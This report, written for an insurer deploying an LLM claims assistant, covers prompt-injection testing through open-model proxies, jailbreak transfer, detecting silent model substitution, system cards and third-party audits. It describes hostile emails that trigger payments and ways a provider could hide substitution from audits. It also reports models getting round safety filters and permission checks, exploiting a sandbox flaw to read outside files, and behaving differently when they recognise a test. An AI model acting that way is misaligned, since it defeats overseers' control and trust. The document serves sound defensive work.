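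All the closed targets are old as of December 2026. The newest, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 mini, came out in May and August 2025. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and GPT-3.5 is older still, though Biswas and colleagues still used it in 2025 as their example of a proprietary model to which their attack transferred. Providers have since trained models to resist more kinds of attack, so attacks may well transfer to current models less often, but these experiments cannot establish that.

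### Open models and their fine-tuned versions

The closest available proxy for a fine-tuned model is the model its supplier started from. Suppose a software company fine-tunes an open-weight model on insurance documents and sells an insurer access to the result without releasing the new weights. The insurer can download the original model and look for attacks that work on it.

Du and colleagues added a small set of trained weights, called a *LoRA adapter*, to each of three open models. They report that attack strings developed on the original models had a success rate of zero on the adapted versions, even though the attack was designed to transfer between models.

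This is a poor guide to ordinary fine-tuning for two reasons. Du and colleagues trained the adapter specifically to defend against such strings. They also didn't count a jailbreak as a success if its string contained certain marker tokens, because the defence aims to make successful attacks traceable. When they ran the same attack directly on the adapted models, it produced 91 jailbreaks, but all of the strings contained the marker tokens, so the reported success rate was still zero.

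In *One Leak Away*, Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025) found substantial transfer after ordinary fine-tuning. They fine-tuned eight open models on each of five common datasets, including general instructions, code and mathematics. GCG attacks built on an original model succeeded against its fine-tuned versions 9% to 40% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 30% to 70% for GCG run directly on those versions. For any one model, the transferred attacks succeeded roughly a third to a little over half as often as the direct ones. Attacks built on a model's own original also transferred better than attacks built on unrelated models.

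To design an attack for this purpose, they then fine-tuned several versions of the original, recorded which jailbreaks worked on them, and trained probes to predict from the original's activations which jailbreaks would work. Jailbreaks found by a search guided by those probes transferred to a version the search had not used between 63% and 89% of the time. The insurer could copy the method, but so could an attacker who knew which open model the supplier had started from.

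### What failed attacks are worth

If an email that worked on the proxy also triggers a payment in the real product, the insurer has found a weakness, even if it doesn't know why the attack transferred or how often others would. A failed email is much harder to interpret, because the hosted model may resist every attack of that kind or only that wording.

Suppose the hosted model is vulnerable and each attack has an independent 30% chance of transferring to it. The chance that 20 attacks all fail is then 0.7^20, or 0.08%, so 20 failures would be strong evidence that the model is not vulnerable.

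But the 20 emails may all rely on the same weakness, such as one trick for making a customer's text look like an instruction from the insurer. If so, they succeed or fail together, and the chance that they all fail is 70%, the same as for a single email.

The last column of the table below gives the probability that the model is vulnerable after the attacks fail, for an insurer that initially put that probability at 50%. It assumes that attacks never work on a model that is not vulnerable. For 20 emails that share one weakness, the probability is 0.7 / (0.7 + 1), or 41%.

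| 20 failed attacks | Chance of this result on a vulnerable model | Remaining probability that the model is vulnerable |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, each with a 30% chance | 0.08% | 0.08% |
| Four weaknesses with five emails each, 30% chance per weakness | 24% | 19% |
| One shared weakness, 30% chance | 70% | 41% |
| Independent, each with a 2% chance | 67% | 40% |

Even fully independent attacks are weak evidence if few of them transfer from the open model to the closed one. The insurer does not know the transfer rate for its own pair of models, and published rates vary too widely to show whether it is low.

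Varied strings can work or fail almost independently of one another. If each of Rajput and Subramanyam's strings had an independent 5% chance of working on Llama 2 13B, at least one of 25 would work on 72% of requests, and at least one of 100 would work on 99%. Rajput and Subramanyam measured 73% and 96%. With 50 strings, they measured 84% rather than the 92% expected under independence, so some requests were probably harder than others. On a hosted model, a filter that catches gibberish could also make every string fail at once, while a fluent hostile email might still get through.

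As a control, the insurer can send the same emails to a deliberately weakened version of its product, such as one whose system prompt no longer warns the model about instructions in customers' emails. If the attacks also fail against the weakened version, their failure against the real product is very weak evidence that the product resists them. If they succeed, the insurer at least knows that its attacks can affect the hosted model. It can then use the failed emails as starting points for a text-guided search, as Zhang and colleagues did with images.

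### How close a proxy can be

Open-weight models are now months behind closed ones in capability. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how long open models took to reach scores that closed models had already reached. On 3 December, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives an average gap of about four months, based on figures from the research group Epoch AI.

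A proxy is more useful in one respect when it is close in capability to the closed model. A model that cannot read a policy or call the payment tool correctly will fail because of its own limitations, so the proxy has to be able to do the assistant's job. The insurer can check that it can by running ordinary claims through the proxy before attacking it.

Models with similar capabilities can have different safety training. Each provider decides which requests its model should refuse, how to train it to treat instructions inside documents, and which filters to run around it. General benchmarks do not measure these choices, so models with similar scores can differ widely in how well they resist attacks. The adapters that Du and colleagues trained changed scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by only 0.7 to 4.2 percentage points. With the adapters, one attack's success rate on the same models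 fell to zero from a range of 38% to 89%, although part of that drop comes from leaving out traceable jailbreaks.

A proxy doesn't have to be as capable as its target. The strings that Rajput and Subramanyam used against GPT-4o came from models with at most 8 billion weights. Gradient search costs more on larger models, so the strongest open model may be a poor use of the budget. Testers would probably find more varied attacks for the same money by using several smaller models from different families, including at least one that is hard to jailbreak.

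## Checking that the tested model is the one in service

Suppose the claims assistant completes 1,000 trials in September without a wrong payment. The 0.3% upper bound on its failure rate applies only to the configuration tested: the model's weights, the software and hardware that served them, the provider's filters, and the insurer's own prompt, documents and settings. If any of these has changed by December, the assistant may fail more or less often. The insurer can record and freeze its own parts, but it relies on the provider and the cloud host to keep the rest fixed or announce changes.

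### What can change under an unchanged name

A *snapshot* is a dated, fixed version of a model offered through an API, such as gpt-4o-2024-11-20. Other names are pointers that the provider moves to newer versions. One such name, chat-latest, points to the newest model in ChatGPT, and OpenAI updated it on 24 June, 6 August and 7 October 2026. A safety test of chat-latest can be out of date within about six weeks. OpenAI recommends other models for production use.

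Model names that look more permanent can also be reassigned to a different version. On 13 January OpenAI switched gpt-realtime-mini, a voice model, from its October 2025 snapshot to its December one. Customers could still request the older version by its dated name until OpenAI shut it down on 23 July.

Even when the weights stay the same, the software that runs them can change. On 3 February OpenAI made GPT-5.2 about 40% faster and told customers the weights were unchanged. Faster software may round numbers differently, which can occasionally change which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks. Most answers would probably stay the same, but OpenAI did not say whether any had changed.

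Two other changes affected the image encoder, the component that converts a picture into numbers the model can process. On 13 March OpenAI fixed a small bug in how GPT-5.4 handled images and told customers, "No action is required." On 25 September it fixed a bug that had degraded image understanding in GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna since their release three days earlier, and advised customers who use images to rerun their evaluations. An insurer that assesses photographs of damaged cars should have retested both times, because a model that reads images better on average can decide some claims differently and may also be better at reading hostile instructions hidden in a photograph.

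Some changes are accidental. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne et al., 2026) cites infrastructure bugs that degraded Claude's answers in 2025. The bugs went undetected for weeks and, at their peak, affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

A company that hosts someone else's open-weight model may run it at lower precision to save money. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, looked at nine hosts and found that only two disclosed optimisations that alter a model's output.

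### Notice and retirement

Providers also retire models, and they give customers very different amounts of warning. The table draws on OpenAI's *Deprecations*, Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, Google's *model versions* for its Vertex AI cloud service, and Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which republishes Google's announcements.

| Service | Notice before retirement | What then happens to requests |
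|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API | At least 6 months for generally available models, 3 months for specialised variants, and as little as 2 weeks for previews | They fail |
| Claude API | At least 60 days for publicly released models | They fail with a "not found" error |
| Gemini API | 29 days for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 14 days for Gemini 4 Argon | Google sends them to another model |
| Google Vertex AI | Google sets the date once the next stable version is out, and blocks new access one month before it | The model is no longer accessible |

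OpenAI does not always give six months' notice. On 14 October 2026, it announced that it would shut down GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 three months later. Its policy allows shorter notice for safety or compliance reasons, but OpenAI cites neither in its entries for these models. Customers can look up a model's shutdown date through the API, so the insurer's software could check it every day.

Anthropic also publishes a date before which it will not retire each active model. For Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November 2026, that date is 9 November 2027. Anthropic tends to give little more than the minimum notice before retiring a model. Customers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had 61 days. Amazon Bedrock and one of Google's two Claude services set their own retirement dates. Anthropic emails customers of its own API, but tells those who use a cloud platform to check the dates themselves.

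Google's redirections on the Gemini API are the riskiest arrangement for a tested product. Since 1 December, requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro have gone to Gemini 3.8 Flash. From 15 December, requests for Gemini 4 Argon will go to Gemini 4 Carbon. The insurer would notice a failed request immediately, but a redirected one can keep the assistant running on a model the insurer has not tested. The insurer should either test the replacement and change the model name in its requests before the redirection starts, or program the assistant to stop on that date.

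Providers retire testing tools as well. On 3 June 2026 OpenAI announced that it would close its hosted Evals platform, which customers used to store and run tests. Existing tests became read-only on 31 October, and the platform was scheduled to close on 30 November. OpenAI directs customers to Promptfoo, another testing tool. Wherever the insurer runs its tests, it should keep its own copy of the test cases and the raw answers, because it cannot collect new answers from a model that has been shut down.

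### Measuring a change in the failure rate

The most direct check is to rerun a fixed set of claims and compare the failure rates. Using the same claims each time ensures that a rise does not come from harder claims. But failure rates also vary by chance, so the insurer needs enough runs to distinguish a real change from noise. For two rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, the approximate number of independent runs on each side is:

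*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 1.96 sets the *significance level* at 5%, so an unchanged product triggers a false alarm in 5% of comparisons. The 0.84 sets the *power* at 80%, so the test detects a real change of this size 80% of the time. Distinguishing a 2% failure rate from a 4% one takes 7.85 × 0.058 / 0.0004, or about 1,140, runs on each side. At 1.5 cents a run, each round costs about $17.

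Rarer failures take many more runs to detect. Detecting a rise in the failure rate from 0.1% to 0.2% takes about 23,500 runs on each side of the comparison, and each round costs about $350.

Frequent checks also produce more false alarms. An insurer that tests every week at the 5% significance level can expect two or three a year even if the model never changes. Testing at the 0.1% level reduces this to about one in 19 years, but the number of runs needed to distinguish 2% from 4% rises to about 2,480.

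### Comparing whole answers

A failure rate records only whether each run passed or failed. Comparing the full text of the answers can reveal a change in the model with far fewer runs.

Gao and colleagues' method does this with a *two-sample test*, which estimates whether two sets of answers could have come from the same source. It scores two answers to the same prompt by counting the positions where their tokens match. Suppose that, on average, two September answers match at 12 positions, two December answers match at 12, and a September answer matches a December one at only 10. The test statistic is 12 + 12 − (2 × 10) = 4. It should be close to zero if the model has not changed.

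The tester can use a *permutation test* to find out whether 4 is unusually high. The tester pools all the answers, then splits them at random into two groups and recalculates the statistic about a thousand times, with a new split each time. If fewer than 5% of the splits give 4 or more, the difference is significant at the 5% level.

Gao and colleagues detected compressed or watermarked versions of open models with a median statistical power of 77.4%, using 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each. They then tested 31 commercial endpoints (addresses to which customers send requests) that served four of Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven gave answers detectably different from those of Meta's published weights. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from the original as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Each audit cost less than $1.

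For a closed model, the insurer has no published weights to use as a reference, so it has to compare the model's current answers with ones it collected earlier. It can detect a change since its safety tests, but it cannot tell whether the provider was already serving a compressed model during those tests.

Logprobs make detecting model changes far cheaper. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that sends a model the single letter "x" and records the logprobs of the most likely first tokens in the reply. Because these vary slightly between identical requests, the method averages each token's logprob over several requests, then compares two periods with a permutation test. On small open models, it detected a single step of fine-tuning. Hourly checks for a year would cost 14 cents at GPT-4.1 prices, compared with $146 for Gao and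 colleagues' test.

The team monitored 189 endpoints for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them to open-weight models. It found none on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. Nobody confirmed any of them. Two hosts, Lambda and Nebius, said they could not share details, and xAI and Fireworks did not reply.

Chauvin and colleagues (2026) achieved similar sensitivity without logprobs by using *border inputs*, prompts for which the two most likely first tokens are almost tied. Suppose both tokens have a logit of 5, and an update raises one of them to 5.01. At a temperature of 1, that token's probability rises only from 50% to 50.25%. At a temperature of 0.001, the 0.01 difference in logits is scaled to 0.01 / 0.001 = 10, so the odds become e^10, or about 22,000 to 1, and the model almost always picks that token instead of alternating between the two.

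To find such prompts, the researchers sent many very short inputs three times each and kept those whose answers varied. Each later check took only 15 requests. Over 23 days, 8 of 53 commercial endpoints changed persistently. In the clearest case, confirmed by its changelog, Together AI redirected requests for a 7-billion-weight Mistral model to a newer 14-billion-weight one on 29 January.

Neither of these methods works on GPT-6 Astra, which doesn't provide logprobs or allow a custom temperature. Claude doesn't provide logprobs either, and the newest version of Anthropic's API rejects any request that sets a temperature.

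An insurer using these models has to sample ordinary text. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that sends 800 short requests, converts the answers into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and compares these with those from an earlier set of answers. It adds up the evidence from successive checks, which avoids the false alarms that come from repeating a simple 5% test. When the team changed a model's family, version, precision or serving software, the monitor raised an alarm at the next check. A change in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6 took 18 checks to detect.

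The same monitor followed one Kimi K2 model at several hosts in November 2025. The endpoint run by Moonshot, the model's creator, was stable throughout, while DeepInfra's triggered an alarm at nearly every check. Another host, Parasail, confirmed that an alarm in December coincided with a move to different hardware after a machine failed.

| Method | What it needs from the API | Size of each check |
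|---|---|---|
| Failure-rate comparison (2% against 4%) | Text | About 1,140 full claims |
| Model Equality Testing | Text | About 250 answers |
| Behavioural fingerprint | Text | 800 short requests |
| Border inputs | Text and a very low temperature | 15 one-word answers |
| Logprob tracking | Logprobs | About 10 one-token answers |

An alarm shows that the output changed, not that the assistant became less safe, so the insurer would rerun its safety tests whenever one of these inexpensive tests raised an alarm. A prompt of just the letter "x" would not reveal a repaired image encoder or a filter that reacts only to suspicious emails, so the set of prompts should include photographs and some emails that come close to triggering the filter.

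### How a provider could defeat the tests

*Model substitution* means supplying a different model from the one the customer pays for. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested several ways of hiding it. The simplest is to answer most requests with the genuine model and the rest with a cheaper one. When 20% of the answers came from a compressed version, Gao and colleagues' test detected the substitution no better than chance.

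A provider could also recognise audit prompts and send only those to the genuine model. Public benchmark questions are easy to recognise, so the insurer should test with claims that look like its normal traffic. Logprob tracking is even easier to stop, because the provider can withhold logprobs. It could also make tracking more expensive by requiring longer answers. In September 2025 OpenAI began requiring at least 16 output tokens from GPT-4.1 models sold through the marketplace OpenRouter, although there is no evidence that it did so to prevent monitoring.

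Newer methods are better at detecting partial substitution. Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, ask models for random numbers or strings, because each model's supposedly random answers follow a distinctive pattern. Suppose 5% of the genuine model's answers look unusual, compared with 65% of the substitute's, and 23% of the host's answers look unusual. The estimated share of substituted requests is then (0.23 − 0.05) / (0.65 − 0.05), or 30%. For pairs of models with sufficiently different patterns, the method detected substitution of 30% of requests 85% of the time on average, with false alarms in 1.7% of cases. But Zhang and colleagues cite work in which a weaker model, after fine-tuning, imitated another model's fingerprint.

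Honest hosts can fail these tests too. Zhang and colleagues compared 15 pairs of hosts that offered the same model and found detectable differences in 14, which they attribute to compression and serving software. *API-TAIL* (2026) warns that comparing a host with a single reference copy confuses legitimate serving choices with substitution. The distinction matters if the insurer wants to accuse a host of cheating, but the insurer needs to retest its product in either case.

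Deliberate deception is probably a smaller risk with a major provider than an unannounced update or a bug. Deception is more plausible with unofficial resellers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) found that one reseller's "GPT-5" gave answers statistically different from those of OpenAI's own API, and cautions that passing this kind of comparison does not prove that a reseller is honest.

### Access that would settle the question

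The provider knows which model it is running. If it committed to giving the right kinds of access, the insurer would not need to infer this from statistics.

The most useful commitment providers could make would be to keep a model snapshot unchanged for a guaranteed period, including its image encoder and default settings as well as its weights. Anthropic's earliest retirement dates guarantee only that a model will remain available until then. Anthropic defines a "legacy" model as one that no longer receives updates, which implies that active models may receive them.

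The insurer also needs notice of every change, including those the provider considers harmless. OpenAI could not know in March whether its image fix would change the insurer's decisions about damaged cars. A cloud host would have to pass these notices on to the insurer. A later section covers what the law requires.

A signed version identifier would let the insurer check whether each answer came from the version it tested. The provider would attach a code to each answer identifying the weights, serving software and filters, with a cryptographic signature that a host could not forge. The insurer could store the code with each claim and stop automatic payments if it differed from the tested version's code. The signature would prove only who issued the code, so the insurer would still have to trust the provider to identify the version correctly.

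Cai and colleagues propose using trusted hardware to verify which model a provider is running. The chip computes a short code from the weights and software it has loaded and signs it, so the customer relies on the chip's manufacturer instead of the provider's word. In their test with an 8-billion-parameter model and 64 simultaneous requests, trusted hardware reduced total output by less than 3% and increased the time to the first token by 16%. A closed provider could use this method without revealing its weights, because the customer needs only the code.

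Finally, the old and new versions should be available at the same time for long enough to compare them. Staff can use saved answers to compare the versions on old test claims, but if they discover a new type of hostile email after the old model has gone, they cannot find out whether the update made the model vulnerable to it.

During an overlap, the insurer can also run new claims through both versions. Suppose it does this with 1,000 claims, and the new version alone fails on 25 while the old version alone fails on 5. If the two versions were equally reliable, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance only about once in 3,000 such comparisons.

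## Provider documents and outside evaluations

The insurer can run an old and a new version side by side and find that the new one fails more often. But only the provider, or someone who has seen its records, can tell an integrator whether the provider already knew about the weakness, what data it excluded from training, and how strong a signal must be before its filters block a message.

Some of them are nearly impossible to work out from queries. If the assistant gives poor answers about a veterinary drug, the provider may have excluded the relevant sources, or the drug may simply be rare in the training data. The answers would look the same in both cases. A filter's threshold is easier to estimate, but the insurer would have to send a long series of increasingly suspicious messages, and the provider might suspend its account.

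If the provider publishes its filter's error rates, the insurer needs only a short calculation to estimate how many emails its staff will have to review. Suppose the filter catches 95% of hostile emails and wrongly flags 0.5% of honest ones, and one email in 1,000 is hostile. Out of 100,000 emails, the filter flags 95 hostile ones and about 500 honest ones, so staff would have to review about 595 emails, of which only 16% are hostile.

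Integrators need to know a provider's test methods as well as its results. A report that no attacks succeeded is hard to interpret unless the provider also discloses how many it tried, how it chose them and whether its filters were on.

### What one system card tells the insurer

A *system card* is a report that a provider publishes with a new model, describing how it tested the model and what it found. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. Fable is the version on general sale. The card is more than 200 pages long, and Anthropic ran most of the tests itself.

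The card contains useful information about ordinary errors, but no failure rate that the insurer could apply to claims. The model is less likely than its predecessors to invent inputs, ignore explicit constraints or falsely claim to have finished a task. When answering factual questions from memory, it declines less often than Mythos 5, so it gives more right and wrong answers. It is also more likely than recent Claude models to follow a system prompt that instructs it to assert something it recognizes as false, if it assesses the harm as low. An insurer whose prompt contains an outdated statement about cover therefore shouldn't rely on the model to flag the error, even when the retrieved policy contradicts the prompt.

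The evidence on hostile emails is better. Gray Swan, a company that runs public red-teaming competitions, tested Fable 5.1 with 1,804 prompt injections in 37 scenarios, some of which involved unintended financial transactions. The attack success rate was 0.1% with one attempt and 1.0% with 15. In the scenarios where the model used software tools, as the claims assistant does, it was 0.0% even with 15 attempts. The strongest model from another provider had an overall rate of 9.2% with 15 attempts.

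However, Gray Swan chose attacks that had worked on many other models and did not adapt them to this one. Anthropic acknowledges this limitation of fixed attack sets. Its own adaptive tests covered coding and controlling a computer screen, but not the tool use most like the claims assistant's. The insurer still has to run its own adaptive attacks.

An insurer also has to find out which model will answer its customers. Fable's cybersecurity and biology filters can pass a request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and this happened in 23% of Gray Swan's runs. The fallback made no measurable difference to the attack success rate, but Opus 4.8 might assess an invoice differently. Anthropic runs detectors for injected instructions in many of its own products. An insurer that uses a cloud host should ask whether its requests get the same detectors and fallback.

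Anthropic reports looking for hidden faults in ways that no customer could repeat, including reviewing the model's training and analyzing its internals. When it monitored internal use, it found no overtly malicious actions or long-term strategic deception. In fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, the model worked around safety filters or permission checks, apparently to finish the user's task. But the description of the training data is only about a paragraph long and names broad sources, such as public web pages and text generated by other models, without giving proportions. The insurer cannot use it to judge whether somebody planted a backdoor in the data.

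The successor's card has the same gap. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that its training section is essentially unchanged. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) notes that in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic's tools for reading the model's internals linked a choice the model made to its awareness of being tested. Anthropic gives little indication of how that awareness changed the model's behaviour, so the insurer cannot tell how far the audit results apply to a model handling real claims. OpenAI acknowledges a similar limitation in its system card for GPT-6 Astra and adds that the model is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol.

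A system card describes a model at the time of release, so the insurer cannot use it to check whether last month's results still hold. Providers do revise their cards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 has a changelog, dated two days after publication, that records corrections to several figures and notes that an earlier version described the initial form of one safeguard. An insurer that relies on a card should save a dated copy and check for revisions.

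Known weaknesses are probably the most useful part of these documents, because the insurer can test for them first. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 discloses that, as a coding or computer-use agent without production safeguards, the model refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison.

### A taxonomy for outside evaluators

A published card contains only what the provider is willing to tell everyone. Charnock and colleagues set out what a provider could give outside evaluators who test models for dangerous capabilities, such as helping to build weapons. They separate model access, information about the model, and time, then combine them into access levels (AL1 to AL3). Each level includes everything in the one before it.

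| Level | Model access | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries, the model's reasoning, versions from during training, a version without refusal training, filters on or off | Excluded topics and sources, system prompt, statements about internal test results, safeguards and how well the filters perform | At least 20 business days |
| AL2 | Fine-tuning, log-probabilities, sampling controls, filter responses | Sampling settings, tool configurations, detailed internal test methods | At least 20 business days |
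| AL3 | Activations, gradients, custom loss functions, filters tested separately | Contents of datasets, full internal reports and transcripts, filter thresholds | More than 20 business days |

Charnock and colleagues suggest AL1 for minor updates and low-risk models, AL2 for significant jumps in capability, and AL3 for the largest jumps or when the release decision depends on the results. They think providers could clearly offer AL2 today. They based the levels partly on published accounts of past evaluations, so private arrangements may give evaluators more access.

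An insurer has little use for some of these items. A version without refusal training helps an evaluator find out whether a model could design a pathogen, but the insurer will never deploy that version. The insurer also doesn't need to know what share of the training data concerns dangerous biology.

Other items would be useful to any customer. AL1, Charnock and colleagues' most basic tier of safety information, includes filter performance, which the staffing calculation above requires. It also includes known vulnerabilities and the types of incident the provider tracks, and the insurer could turn each of these into a test case. Detailed test methods, from AL2, would show whether the provider's prompt-injection results apply to an agent that reads emails. The most detailed tier includes the share of training data in each language, which would help an insurer with Hungarian customers decide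 how much to test in Hungarian.

A customer can keep testing a model for as long as it is on sale, but time becomes short when the provider retires it. Under Google's 14 days' notice for Gemini 4 Argon, an insurer that starts testing the replacement only when the notice arrives has about ten business days, half the minimum in AL1.

More documents do not make up for limited access to the model. Charnock and colleagues note that backdoors are very hard to find with queries alone, even for someone who has the full dataset. Having many documents is also of little use to an evaluator who has only a week to read them.

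### Who gets deeper access now

Government institutes have had some of the deepest access. By 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic had given the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation several versions of their safety filters, filter scores, details of the safeguards' design and lists of documented vulnerabilities. But the UK institute and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 that year. Apollo was concerned that the model's low rates of deception might partly reflect its awareness of being tested, which is difficult to investigate in a few days.

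METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced models, received more in 2026. For Claude Mythos 5 in June, METR (2026) had API access and a little company information. It ran 38 of its hardest software tasks but could not establish an upper limit on the model's capabilities. For Mythos 5.1 in September, METR (2026) had ten business days of API access with the model's reasoning visible. Anthropic also supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answered a questionnaire and made a staff member available for an interview.

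METR's longest engagement at Anthropic ran from 12 August to 29 October, with a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing, staffing and AI use. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that METR still did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models.

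*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) contains METR's main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The agreement allowed METR to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material, so a customer can tell which conclusions it has to take on trust.

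Deep access also let METR disagree with Anthropic based on the same evidence. Anthropic shared a private version of its August risk report with METR. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models were low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

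### Different models for vetted customers

Some customers can get a version of a model that is not on general sale. Claude Mythos 5.2 has the same weights as the version on general sale, but looser safeguards. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos through two verification programmes. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI said it would first give a group of testers access to the model's most advanced cybersecurity capabilities, then extend access for defensive work through Daybreak Blue, part of its Daybreak programme. Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* describes a similar arrangement for Google's Flash Cyber model.

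These programmes are poorly suited to product safety testing. They exist to let defenders and scientists do work that the normal filters would block, which an insurer doesn't need to do to learn how its assistant handles vets' bills. The insurer would also be testing a version with looser filters than the one its customers use.

They could help in two narrower ways. An approved security team could use a specialised model for automated red-teaming. A tester with access to both Fable and Mythos could also send both the same hostile email. If Mythos ordered the payment in repeated runs and Fable did not, Fable's extra filters would be the likely reason. The comparison would rarely reveal much about ordinary fraud, because cybersecurity and biology filters do not look for it.

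### One evaluator for many customers

METR's 11 weeks at Anthropic amounted to about 27 person-weeks of work. If 1,000 customers each ran an investigation of that size, the investigations would take about 600 working years in total, and Anthropic's staff would have to answer the same questions 1,000 times. Instead, one independent evaluator could examine the model with deep access, and customers could rely on its report, much as investors rely on a financial audit.

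*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes such a system for the most capable models. Auditors would use non-public information to check the developer's safety and security claims, give the full report to the company's board, and publish a summary or redacted version. The audits would cover ordinary malfunctions that harm users or their property, as well as misuse, theft of models or user data, and social harms such as addiction to AI. This scope makes them much more relevant to an insurer than an evaluation limited to dangerous capabilities.

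Each report would state one of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence the audit supports. An AAL-1 audit relies heavily on information from the company and mainly concerns one system. Brundage and colleagues describe AAL-1 as the peak of current practice and recommend it as the starting point for all frontier developers. They want the leading companies to reach AAL-2 soon, which requires more non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader look at the company. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company.

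An insurer could use these levels to decide how much to rely on a finding. If an AAL-1 report concludes that the provider found no backdoors, the insurer is still trusting the provider to have shared the relevant results.

The auditor also has to be independent. METR worked on the September evaluations without pay, which removes one motive to please the provider. However, Anthropic could review and edit METR's summaries before METR approved the final text. Brundage and colleagues would let companies correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions. They also call for auditors to disclose financial relationships and to wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs.

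A report has to specify which model version it covers and when its conclusions expire. Brundage and colleagues suggest that findings should lapse automatically when an assumption behind them no longer holds, which would improve on current practice. METR's (2026) published observations for Claude Mythos 5.2 are dated 23 September, nearly seven weeks before the model's release, and cover a snapshot that METR elsewhere calls "Model 3 Early". Customers cannot know how closely that snapshot resembled the released model.

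Current evaluations also focus on questions that matter little to an insurer. Before the release of Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) examined whether the model could greatly accelerate AI research, and expressly did not assess its alignment. Gray Swan's prompt-injection benchmark is much closer to what the insurer needs.

Even an ideal audit report would not cover the insurer's own product. The auditor might find that the model rarely follows instructions hidden in documents, but the insurer's software could copy the text of a customer's attachment into the system prompt, where the model treats it as an instruction from the insurer. The auditor could not have tested for that mistake without the insurer's code. The auditor also would not know which policy documents the software retrieves, what the payment tool accepts, or how customers in a particular country describe a broken windscreen. Gringras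 found that a single scaffold can lower one model's safety score and raise another's, so the insurer cannot simply adjust the auditor's figures to fit its product.

The report could still save the insurer work. If the auditor has already run gradient searches and looked for backdoors, the insurer can spend its own budget testing its prompt, its tools and realistic fraud attempts.

### Why providers restrict access

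Providers worry that outsiders with deep access could steal the model itself, training methods, or architectural details, some of which testers can infer from log-probabilities. An evaluator who works for several companies could also unintentionally carry knowledge from one to another. Anthropic said that its redactions to METR's report were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers."

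Access also creates a risk of misuse. Someone with a version of a model that never refuses requests could use it to plan a cyberattack, and a leaked list of filter weaknesses would help attackers. Testing can also go wrong when no one misuses the access. During outside testing of Mythos 5.1, the model exploited a flaw in a partner's *sandbox*, an isolated environment for running software, and read files outside it. Anthropic rated the incident as low severity.

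Anthropic has since tightened its rules as its models have become more capable. According to its September card, external evaluations must now run with the blocking filters on. Charnock and colleagues included the ability to turn filters off in AL1, the lowest of their three levels, so access to this option has moved away from their recommendation.

Deep access also takes staff time. Staff have to negotiate terms, set up accounts, answer questions and check the report for secrets, often while they are also trying to release the model. Charnock and colleagues suggest standard terms and a dedicated contact person. These would reduce the work, but a provider still could not offer every customer a METR-style engagement.

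These objections are much stronger against opening access to all customers than against admitting a few vetted evaluators, because a provider with thousands of business accounts has to assume that some belong to competitors or criminals. Their strength also depends on the kind of information. Publishing a filter's overall error rate reveals much less than publishing its threshold or the prompts that defeat it.

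Charnock and colleagues argue that existing protections can probably deal with most of the risks. These protections include confidentiality agreements, temporary accounts, logs of everything an evaluator does, and giving each evaluator only what the task requires. Brundage and colleagues point out that companies already share secrets with financial auditors and security testers. The comparison is reasonable for documents but weaker for a model without safeguards, because a dishonest evaluator could use the model itself in an attack, for example on a power station.

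Three technical or physical arrangements could allow deeper testing without handing over the weights:

- **Controlled research APIs** keep the model on the provider's servers and let approved users run selected tests on its internals. The grey-box part is proven technology, since providers have sold log-probabilities and fine-tuning through ordinary APIs. But in January 2026 Charnock and colleagues knew of no case in which outside evaluators had tried white-box access on a closed model.
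- **On-site work** lets evaluators read sensitive material under supervision. METR's autumn assessment showed that a provider will share extensive internal data with a small outside team for 11 weeks. It did not test whether outsiders can safely work with a closed model's weights or gradients.
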